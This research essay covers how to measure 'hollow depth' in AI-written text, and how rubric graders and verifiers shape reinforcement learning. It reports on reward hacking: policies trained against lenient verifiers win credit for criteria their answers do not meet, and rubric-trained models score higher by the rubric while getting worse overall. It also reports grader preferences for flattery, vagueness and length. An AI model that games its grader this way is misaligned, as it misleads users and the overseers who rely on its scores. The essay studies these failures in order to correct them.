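The experts ranked human drafts first on all five questions. For overall usefulness, human drafts received a rating of 1,669 and GPT-5.2, the best AI system, received 1,449, so the human draft should win about 78% of the time. With Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, as the judge, human drafts received 310 and GPT-5.2 received 2,490. Taken literally, those ratings mean that a human draft would beat GPT-5.2's about once in 280,000 comparisons.

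Nearly all of this disagreement concerns the human drafts. Without them, Qwen and the experts rank the nine AI systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.97 (1 means the same order). Such a judge could still mislead a comparison of four copies of one model. Training with a strong grader could make a copy write more like a human expert, and the judge might then mark that copy down for the improvement the experiment is meant to detect.

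Better judges made smaller errors. With the human drafts included, Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation with the experts of 0.47 for Qwen (their published ratings imply about 0.64), 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then built LitJudge, which adds similar past comparisons, the experts' verdicts on them, and research gaps taken from human drafts to the prompt. This raised the correlations to 0.79, 0.95 and 0.98. Qwen with randomly chosen examples reached only 0.63, so the choice of examples mattered.

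A judge can rank ten systems correctly while misjudging many of their answers, so even a high rank correlation doesn't show that it judges single answers reliably. Before calibration, Qwen agreed with the experts on only 61% of individual comparisons, but with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 75%. Model judges can therefore share a bias, and their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

The experts often disagreed on the questions closest to hollowness. Pairs of experts agreed on 86% of comparisons of overall usefulness, but on only 56% for claim support and for research suggestions. Length may also explain part of the experts' preference, because the protocol does not match drafts for length.

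### Looking inside the model

One could also ignore a model's stated ratings and examine its embedding of a sentence, the long list of numbers that represents the sentence internally. For the 2026 student report *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs*, Thomas collected 200 quotations from well-known authors, 200 pseudo-profound statements from a template program and 200 mundane observations. Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model, turned each into 4,096 numbers. A simple classifier using all of these numbers classified 98% of the statements correctly.

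This doesn't amount to a detector of depth. When Thomas compressed the numbers to three dimensions, the quotations and the pseudo-profound statements partly overlapped, and the main dimension tracked how concrete the words were (a correlation of 0.66). On a five-point scale of concreteness, the quotations scored 2.47, the pseudo-profound statements 2.41 and the mundane ones 3.04, so a measure built on that dimension would treat the quotations and the pseudo-profound statements alike. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the 130 templates or the rhythm of a literary quotation rather than meaning.

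Thomas also asked the chat version of Llama-3, which had gone through preference training, to rate the similarity of pairs of statements. Its ratings covered 180 of the statements, and the categories overlapped more than they had in the base model. Thomas suggests that preference training may have blurred the distinction, which would fit the training-signal account. But the base model's result came from embeddings and the chat model's from prompted ratings, and the prompt asked about similarity without mentioning profundity. The comparison also covered only one model family and included no new human ratings, so it is weak evidence at most.

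### A procedure

No single instrument is good enough, but the ways the instruments fail suggest how to combine them. The procedure below has five parts, and the experimenter should set all its thresholds before training.

The measurement starts with blind expert comparison. Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed fairly well about which of two drafts was more useful, while Shaib and colleagues' editors hardly agreed about whether a single text was slop. This favours comparisons for the overall verdict, though only as a rough guide, because the texts and the measures of agreement differ. Experts on the subject see two unlabelled answers to the same held-out question, in random order and in plain text. They choose the one that would teach a reader more true things about the question and write down why. They may look things up. They also need the options "tie" and "both hollow", because a comparison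 alone can't show that the better answer is still bad.

Length needs its own control. The simplest method is to give every arm the same word limit and to compare only answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%. If that leaves too few pairs, the experimenter can estimate the effect of length from the comparisons themselves:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \log\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

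Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the qualities of the two arms, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\gamma$ is how strongly readers prefer longer answers. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the two arms are equally good, an answer twice as long wins two thirds of the time. The method fails if one arm's answers are always longer, because the effect of length then can't be separated from the difference in quality. The experimenter should also report the uncorrected result, since cutting padding is a real improvement and the correction removes part of it from the estimate.

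Next, two people independently rewrite each sentence as the plainest claims it makes, and keep only the claims that both found. This stops a generous reader from supplying a meaning that the sentence lacks. A subject expert then checks the list without seeing the original prose, so that its polish can't affect the verdict. The expert marks each claim as wrong, unsupported (it needs evidence or an example and the answer gives none) or sound. True claims that the intended reader already knew count as trivial. A sentence with no claim counts as one empty item.

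Follow-up questions test whether the model can apply its sound claims. For each claim, the expert writes a case whose answer follows from it and records that answer in advance. The case should be unfamiliar, because otherwise the model might remember the answer. The model sees its own paragraph and the case in a fresh conversation. The score on these questions stays separate from the count of hollow items, since a model can write a true sentence that it can't apply.

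The last measure is a deletion test, in which a reader removes one sentence at a time and lists what the answer has lost. If it has lost nothing of value, the sentence stays out. Restoring every sentence before removing the next would hide repetition, because two sentences with the same content would each look necessary, or each look useless, depending on how the reader treated the other. A sentence that only connects two others may stay if the answer is hard to follow without it.

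To count hollow answers, the experimenter could say that an answer has hollow depth if readers rate it at least 3 out of 5 for insight after a single quick reading, but fewer than half of its items are sound. The first condition excludes dull, empty answers, which are a different failure. The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the experimenter should report the underlying counts with the result.

Human grading is slow but affordable. Shaib and colleagues' editors spent four to seven minutes on each passage, which averaged 55 words, and were paid $35 to $45 an hour. If two readers each spent seven minutes on every answer, grading 200 short answers from each of four arms would take about 190 hours and cost roughly $7,500 at the editors' rates. Subject experts would probably cost more. A calibrated model judge could screen a larger sample, provided that it was not used in training and that experts check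 a random share of its verdicts from every arm.

### The procedure applied to one paragraph

Suppose a model answers the question "Why do people need sleep?" with this invented paragraph of 100 words:

> Sleep is not an absence but a quiet conversation between the body and time. Each night we surrender the self in order to recover it. While we are awake, a substance called adenosine builds up in the brain and makes us sleepy. Sleep clears it, which is why waking can feel like a return. People who sleep badly often feel tired the next day. In deep sleep the brain switches off completely so that it can repair itself. Many great thinkers have found their best ideas in sleep. To sleep is to trust the world enough to let it go.

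Ten lay readers give the answer an average of 3.8 out of 5 for insight on a quick reading. Five of six experts prefer a plainer answer of 104 words. The two answers are within 10% of each other in length, so the comparison needs no correction for length.

| Sentence | Plain claims | Verdict | Loss if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The body does something during sleep | Trivial | Nothing |
| 2 | People lose consciousness at night and regain it | Trivial | Nothing |
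| 3 | Adenosine builds up while people are awake; it makes them sleepy | Sound; sound | Two sound claims |
| 4 | Adenosine falls during sleep | Sound | One sound claim |
| 5 | Bad sleep makes people tired | Trivial | Nothing |
| 6 | The brain switches off in deep sleep; it repairs itself then | Wrong; unsupported | An error and a vague claim |
| 7 | Many great thinkers had their best ideas in sleep | Unsupported | A claim without a single name |
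| 8 | None | Empty | Nothing |

The last sentence shows why extraction takes two people. One of them read it as "people sleep worse when they feel unsafe", which is a reasonable claim, but the other found no claim in it. The paragraph therefore has ten items: nine claims (three sound, three trivial, two unsupported and one wrong) and one empty sentence. With 30% of its items sound and a first impression of 3.8, it counts as hollow.

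The three sound claims each get a follow-up question:

- Two people both slept eight hours, but one got up at five and the other at nine. Who should be sleepier at ten in the evening?
- A drug blocks the effect of adenosine without removing any of it. How will someone feel when the drug wears off?
- How should a long nap in the late afternoon affect falling asleep that night?

Suppose the model gets the first two right and says the nap will make it easier to fall asleep. It can then apply two of its three sound claims.

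Deletion leaves only the third and fourth sentences, 29 of the 100 words. It also reveals that they mostly explain why people get sleepy, whereas the question was why people need sleep. The claim count missed this problem, which Shaib and colleagues would code as a failure of relevance. An expert who compared whole answers would probably notice it too, which is a good reason to keep the comparison alongside the counts.

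### Experts and lay readers

The two groups differ most in how they treat text that sounds right. Thomas reports that 81.7% of participants in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments rated pseudo-profound statements at least "somewhat profound". Expertise alone doesn't fully protect against this, since the Polish examiners were also impressed at first by the models' judgments and found the bad reasoning only on closer examination. Experts can check a text and know enough to see what needs checking, but an expert who has thirty seconds per answer may do little better than a lay reader.

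Skill in writing doesn't replace knowledge of the subject either. Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors knew good prose, but their agreement on factual errors (kappa) was 0.51 for one pair and about zero for the other two. Such editors should be able to notice that the first sentence about sleep is inflated, but they might well miss that the brain stays active in deep sleep.

The main result has to come from subject experts who have time to check the text. Readers who judge by appearance would repeat the error that the final score is meant to detect. If the model trained with the weak grader learned to sound profound, quick ratings from lay readers might even rank it first.

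Lay readers' first impressions are still needed to tell hollow depth from ordinary bad writing. Lay readers also decide what is trivial, because the role of adenosine is familiar to a sleep researcher but may be new to the person who asked. The difference between lay and expert judgments is a useful result in itself. If training with the weak grader raises an arm's lay ratings while its share of sound claims falls, the reward has trained the model to write text that seems deeper but has less substance.

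## Building a better grader and checking that it is better

The strong arm of the experiment needs a grader that scores hollow answers below sound ones, and the experimenter has to check this before training starts. A common way to build one is to replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually specific to one prompt. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational testing and require the criteria to be explicit, organised, separable and possible to check one at a time. During training, a language model called the verifier reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets.

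### From criteria to a reward

An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as an example. It meets an absence-based criterion by being correct or by leaving something out. If $P$ is the set of positive criteria and $N$ the set of negative ones, which name faults, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i m_i + \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|\,(1 - v_j)}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i + \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|}$$

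where $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, and $v_j$ is 1 if it commits fault $j$. Both are 0 otherwise. An answer therefore earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and every fault it avoids, as a share of all the weights.

Suppose a grader compares two answers to the question of why people forget things. One explains everything the rubric asks for but is padded, opening with the claim that "to forget is to let the past slip from memory". The other explains only the two main causes.

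| Criterion | Weight | Padded answer | Spare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that similar memories interfere | 5 | Met | Met |
| Explains that unused memories become harder to recall | 3 | Met | Met |
| Gives an everyday example | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Restates the question as insight | −4 | Committed | Avoided |
| Reward | | 10/14 = 0.71 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

Without the negative criterion, the padded answer scores 10/10 and the concise one 8/10, so their ranking reverses. In a GRPO group of just these two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of the score difference, so reversing the ranking reverses the whole update.

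The result depends on the fault's weight. The padded answer gains 2 points from its example, so it would still win, 10/11 to 9/11, if the fault had a weight of 1, and would tie if the weight were 2. Most rubrics list many things to include and few to avoid, because nobody can list in advance every way an answer can go wrong. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) prompts a language model to correct for this by raising the weights of absence-based criteria. The penalty for violating one should be at least as large as the points the answer could gain by meeting more of the presence-based criteria that criterion guards.

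Some researchers subtract the weight of each fault and divide by the total of the positive weights alone. The padded answer then scores 6/10 and the spare one 8/10. For any one prompt, this score is a shifted and rescaled version of the reward above, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either. This no longer holds if the program also clips negative scores to zero, as in the standard formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. An answer that gives an example, explains nothing and commits the fault scores −2/10, which is clipped to 0. A blank answer also scores 0, so the two get the same advantage.

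A weighted sum also lets easy criteria make up for a hard one. An answer that gives an example and mentions disuse, but never mentions interference, earns 5 points, the same as an answer that explains only interference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats learning to exploit this as a form of reward hacking. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns the group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group.

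### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria. Experts like these know which omissions matter and which errors are dangerous, but their time is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write grading criteria from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The two training sets, one medical and one scientific, each had about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using GRPO with 16 sampled answers per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, either by checking each criterion separately or by giving a single rating from 1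 to 10 based on the whole rubric.

The single rating worked better overall. Compared with training on GPT-4o-mini's ratings without a rubric, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. GPT-4o-mini also scored the final HealthBench answers, so that gain may partly reflect the policy learning what GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure the quality of prose.

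A further experiment compared the sources directly. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9 |

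A model given a good reference answer wrote criteria about as useful as the physicians'. When it wrote the rubric without that answer, the rubric was hardly better than simply rating responses against the answer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on giving the grader expert knowledge in some form.

The policy can therefore learn facts from such rubrics. For example, one criterion in the medical set requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

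The same work also gives a reason for caution about negative criteria, since removing the pitfalls from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model cannot easily predict the errors a policy will make. Their published example suggests another cause. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric penalises an answer for failing to mention a risk, so a policy avoids the penalty by writing more. The fault in the table above works as a criterion only because its author already knew what the bad answer would look like.

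### Revising criteria during training

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) therefore started from human-written rubrics and added criteria while the policy was learning. Before each update, the current policy answered the same prompt as a control model, which was either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, then compared eight pairs of answers, listed differences that the rubric did not cover and turned them into new criteria. After merging duplicates, the method added about eight criteria per prompt.

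They illustrate this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds the true but irrelevant fact that the precipitate dissolves slightly in acid. Both get full marks under the original rubric, and comparing them shows what the rubric is missing. The new criteria included one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

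They justify the method with a bound. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. If $g_U$ is the update that the true quality would produce and $g_R$ the update from the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the omitted criteria, and the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The more weight the rubric omits, the further training can go wrong. This is only an upper limit, and it does not predict which criteria o3-mini will find.

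AlpacaEval uses an automatic judge to compare a model's answers with a fixed set of answers. Its results are useful for studying hollow text because they are corrected for length. The policy was again a version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training reward | Win rate (%) | Win rate corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Rating by o3-mini, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Fixed human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 |
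| Revised rubric, starting model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Revised rubric, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The fixed rubric raised the raw win rate by 16 points, but correcting for length removed the entire gain. Most of the raw gain probably came from longer answers, although the correction may also remove credit for useful content that takes more words. The revised rubrics kept a gain of two or three points after the correction.

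Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to base new criteria on the answers and not on its own knowledge. If o3-mini follows this instruction, it limits how many new facts the grader can introduce through revision, which is an advantage for the test. But revision also changes the strong grader during the run, so the experimenter has to check the later criteria as well as the first ones.

In self-critique, the model judges its own answers, so the grading uses no outside knowledge. Kimi K2, a well-known open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used self-critique in training. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria could write a few trivial ones that any answer satisfies, such as "mentions memory" for the question about forgetting.

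Such criteria can still be informative. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes a model rewarded only for how well its reasoning met criteria it had proposed itself, not for correct results. Its reasoning improved steadily. When the researchers replaced these rewards with random numbers, the model did not improve, and its performance dropped suddenly at around 200 steps. Motwani and colleagues avoided the risk of trivial criteria by supplying the list themselves. Criteria can also come from expert prose, to which Li and colleagues fitted their rubrics.

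### Open-ended questions and vague criteria

The question limits how precise any writer can make the rubric. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *QUBRIC* that a request such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any list to cover. Rubric writers then fall back on vague criteria that verifiers apply inconsistently.

They distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading from criteria that assume the verifier already has it. For example, a verifier only has to check that the explanation is there to apply "The response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", but it has to decide what is accurate to apply "The response provides a scientifically accurate explanation". Four models agreed with a reference model, Claude Sonnet 4, more closely on the first kind (an average kappa of 0.72) than on the second (0.61). There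 were only 59 criteria of the second kind, but all four models showed lower agreement on them.

Vague criteria make it easier for hollow text to score well. A verifier deciding whether an essay on forgetting "offers real insight" faces the same problem as a reader rating profundity. Specific criteria are more reliable, but they give away more facts because they contain the answer, so the experimenter can't treat reliability as the only goal.

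Making a question narrower helps only if it stays answerable. Zhang and colleagues started with a user's question about safe testosterone levels in men. In a simple rewrite, the question became what upper limit a particular medical society's 2018 guideline gives. All four sample answers to that version failed all six criteria. Criteria that every answer fails have no effect on which answers training favours, because they give every answer the same score.

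Their own method first extracts key points from the answers of several stronger models, then builds a scenario from which one or two of those points can be inferred. In the new version of the testosterone question, a sports medicine consultant sees a high reading in an Olympic powerlifter's health assessment. Ten of the new question's 13 criteria distinguished between the sample answers. Across the training set, the share of criteria that check a specific fact fell from 66.6% to 37.7%, and the share that check a chain of reasoning rose from 5.9% to 24.6%. This shift should also mean that the rubric reveals fewer facts.

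They then trained a model with 32 billion parameters. On the creative-writing prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, training with rubrics for the original questions left its score almost unchanged (51.6 before, 51.2 after), while the full method raised it to 58.9. On the hard prompts, the score was 71.0 before training, 68.6 with the original questions and 76.5 with the full method. Part of the gain came from a filter that kept only questions of suitable difficulty, rather than from better criteria. Removing the filter lowered the score on the hard prompts by 6.8 points.

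For the question about forgetting, a rewrite in this style might be: "A couple changed the code on their front door a month ago. She can no longer recall the old code, but he can, because he still uses it at work. Explain why in three sentences." The rubric can then include the role of practice and the competition from the new code. Every trained arm must get the rewritten questions. The final test should also include open questions, because they leave the most room for hollow answers.

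### Agreement with experts

A grader can judge badly even with a sensible rubric, so the experimenter has to measure how often the strong and weak graders agree with experts.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether graders could pick the more popular of two stories. The stories came from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts, and those in each pair had received clearly different numbers of upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge tested without special training, picked the more popular story in 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. With 2,480 test pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the five-point lead is unlikely to be chance. With 100 pairs, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the same lead could easily be chance.

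The preparation of the pairs mattered as much as their number. The story with more votes was always posted later, so it could not have won by being visible for longer. Initially, the preferred story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often. A small reward model trained without this correction reached only 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. If the test set had kept the imbalance, that preference would have raised the model's score and looked like good judgement.

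Upvotes, however, measure popular taste rather than expert judgment. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. That may be a reasonable standard for entertainment, but a grader could match popular taste perfectly and still reward an essay that only sounds wise. The labels for detecting hollow text should come from subject experts, as the final scores do.

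Experts should also grade answers on individual criteria, because a rubric grader can fail even when its criteria are good. Rezaei and colleagues collected human verdicts on two to six answers for each of 1,000 prompts and compared several verifiers with them. The verifiers averaged 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares training with a weak and a strong verifier, also reports a similar check before training, against the majority vote of a reference panel.

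The number of pairs needed depends on how precise the claim is. If a grader agrees with experts on 80 of 100 pairs, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. With the same agreement on 400 pairs, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%.

### False positives

Two verifiers that agree with humans equally often overall can have opposite effects on training. Zhang and colleagues compared five models' verdicts with human verdicts on 100 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion.

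| Verifier | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |

A false positive gives an answer credit for a criterion it did not meet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B differ by only two points in agreement, but nearly all of Claude's errors are too strict and nearly all of Qwen's are too lenient. The annotators could see the models' verdicts and reasoning, which may have influenced them, and 100 judgments is a small sample. Still, the difference between 1 false positive and 16 is hard to explain by chance alone.

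For hollow text, a verifier that is too lenient is usually worse than one that is too strict. If a lenient verifier gives credit to an answer that mentions interference without explaining it, training makes such answers more common. A strict verifier withholds credit from some good answers, which slows learning and can stop it if every answer fails, but it doesn't directly reward hollow ones.

The padded-answer example shows how accurate the verifier has to be. Suppose it flags a restated question with probability $p$ when the answer contains one and $q$ when it doesn't. If it makes no other errors, the padded answer's average reward is $(14 - 4p)/14$ and the spare answer's is $(12 - 4q)/14$, so the spare answer scores higher on average only if $p - q$ exceeds 0.5. A verifier that flags the fault 60% of the time when it is present and 15% of the time when it is absent would still give the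 padded answer a higher average reward, even though the rubric is right.

The experimenter should therefore report a false-positive rate for each kind of criterion, as a share of the answers that experts say failed. If a grader gives 16 false positives in 100 judgments, and experts say 40 of those answers failed, the rate is 40% rather than 16%. For negative criteria, the equivalent error is missing a fault.

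### A taste for length, jargon and vagueness

Average agreement can hide a consistent preference for one bad feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by changing one feature of an answer at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more like a list. The model then rewrote that version to be plain again, so that both answers in the final pair had been through the same process. People and graders chose between the two. There were 100 pairs per feature and three human votes on each pair.

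One example compares a specific answer, that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, with a vague one, that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague answer is broader but makes weaker claims, so it is hard to fault and close to hollow depth.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three general models used as judges. Across all features, the graders chose the altered answer more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The general models made their largest errors on length and vagueness. They also preferred flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

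Some of this seems to have come from the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. This slight lean could exist because experts use technical terms and also tend to be right. The reward models turned such leans into stronger preferences. On the altered pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. This is some of the most direct evidence for the first half of the training-signal account, because the graders favoured the appearance of expertise where people did not. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policies, so it doesn't show that training against such graders produces hollow text.

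They corrected the reward models by training them on counterfactual examples. They took pairs of answers from the original training data where neither answer had the unwanted feature, and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The reward model then trained on the new pair, with the chosen answer still marked as better. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons to limit side effects.

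The correction reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and barely changed their scores on a general test. But it raised disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The uncorrected models had chosen lists as often as people did and flattery less often, so the correction pushed them too far. An experimenter should measure each preference first and correct only those that differ from the experts'.

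The same technique can test for hollow depth directly. The experimenter takes a sound explanation of forgetting and makes two rewrites of equal length. Both use a grave, abstract style, but one keeps every claim and the other replaces the claims with empty ones. Comparing the original with the rewrite that keeps its claims shows how much style alone changes the grader's score. Comparing the two rewrites shows whether the score falls when the substance is missing. Experts judge the same pairs, because a sound explanation in a grave style may still deserve a decent score.

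These pairs must not be used in any correction, and a different model should write them. In the counterfactual training pairs, only the rejected answer was GPT-4o's rewrite, so a grader could learn to mark down GPT-4o's phrasing without getting better at detecting vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test partly controls for this, because both answers in each test pair were rewrites.

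## Training with a more accurate verifier and the same kind of rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, examines how a verifier's accuracy affects training. The experiment includes an untrained model, a copy trained with a weak verifier and a copy trained with a strong one, but no copy trained on random rewards.

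They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated criteria. In each field, they trained one copy of the model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Both copies had the same rubrics and training settings.

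A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics, and its majority vote served as the reference. The table compares each verifier with that vote on the untrained model's answers. The error rates are shares of all judgments.

| Verifier | Field | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
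| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

### Credit for criteria the answers do not meet

A rising reward can come from better answers or from more mistakes by the verifier. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 updates and looked only at criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

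$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion at this checkpoint but not at the previous one, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer fails it. The sums cover the criteria of all 300 evaluation prompts.

An invented example with one prompt shows the calculation:

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier before | Verifier now | Panel members who accept |
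|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how similar memories interfere | 5 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Says that stress can impair recall | 3 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Gives an everyday example | 2 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Says that unused memories fade | 3 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |

The last criterion doesn't count, because its credit is not new. The new credit has a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects half of it, so the rate is 50%. A majority vote would also reject the claim about stress, which would raise the rate to 80%. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the measure conservative.

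Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate can rise because false credit increases or because genuine improvements run out. In either case, most of the new credit that GPT-4o-mini gave late in training was for things that no panel member could find in the answers.

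The problem also occurred in larger models. Mahmoud and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The panel gave these larger models higher scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

They also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. GPT-5.4 described each failure, and a smaller model classified it. The examples in this table are invented.

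| Verifier's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The rubric asks for two causes of forgetting and the answer gives one |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The rubric asks why similar memories interfere and the answer says only that they do |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The rubric asks about interference and the answer discusses distraction |

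In all three kinds of error, the verifier gives credit to an answer that comes close to the right idea but doesn't contain it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger verifier, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

HealthBench provided a separate check, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The scores below are percentages on 1,000 prompts.

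| Updates | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The weak arm peaked at 200 updates and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter, but its published scores work out to 19%). The strong arm kept nearly all of its gain. Both finished well above the untrained model, so even GPT-4o-mini's rewards improved the answers, as measured by HealthBench.

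Stopping the weak run at its peak would have avoided the decline, but GPT-4o-mini's rewards gave no warning, since they kept rising almost to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers $y$, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\right]$$

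where $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ the question, $C$ the rubric, and each logarithm is an average per token (a word or piece of a word). As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy writes more as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 updates of them. It can therefore help decide when to stop, but it only tracks success on the rubric.

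### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The most important result for hollow text comes from the medical copy trained with the strong verifier. When the three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

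| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Verifier mistakes can't explain most of this, because frontier models also preferred the trained answers when they applied the rubric. The rubric itself led these models to give higher scores to answers they otherwise considered worse.

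A more accurate verifier still reduced the loss in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. (The 0.95 figure differs slightly from the three-judge average in the table; GPT-5.4 alone gave 0.94.) But none of the four trained copies overtook the untrained model. The closest was the science copy trained with the strong verifier, which won 37.6% of comparisons.

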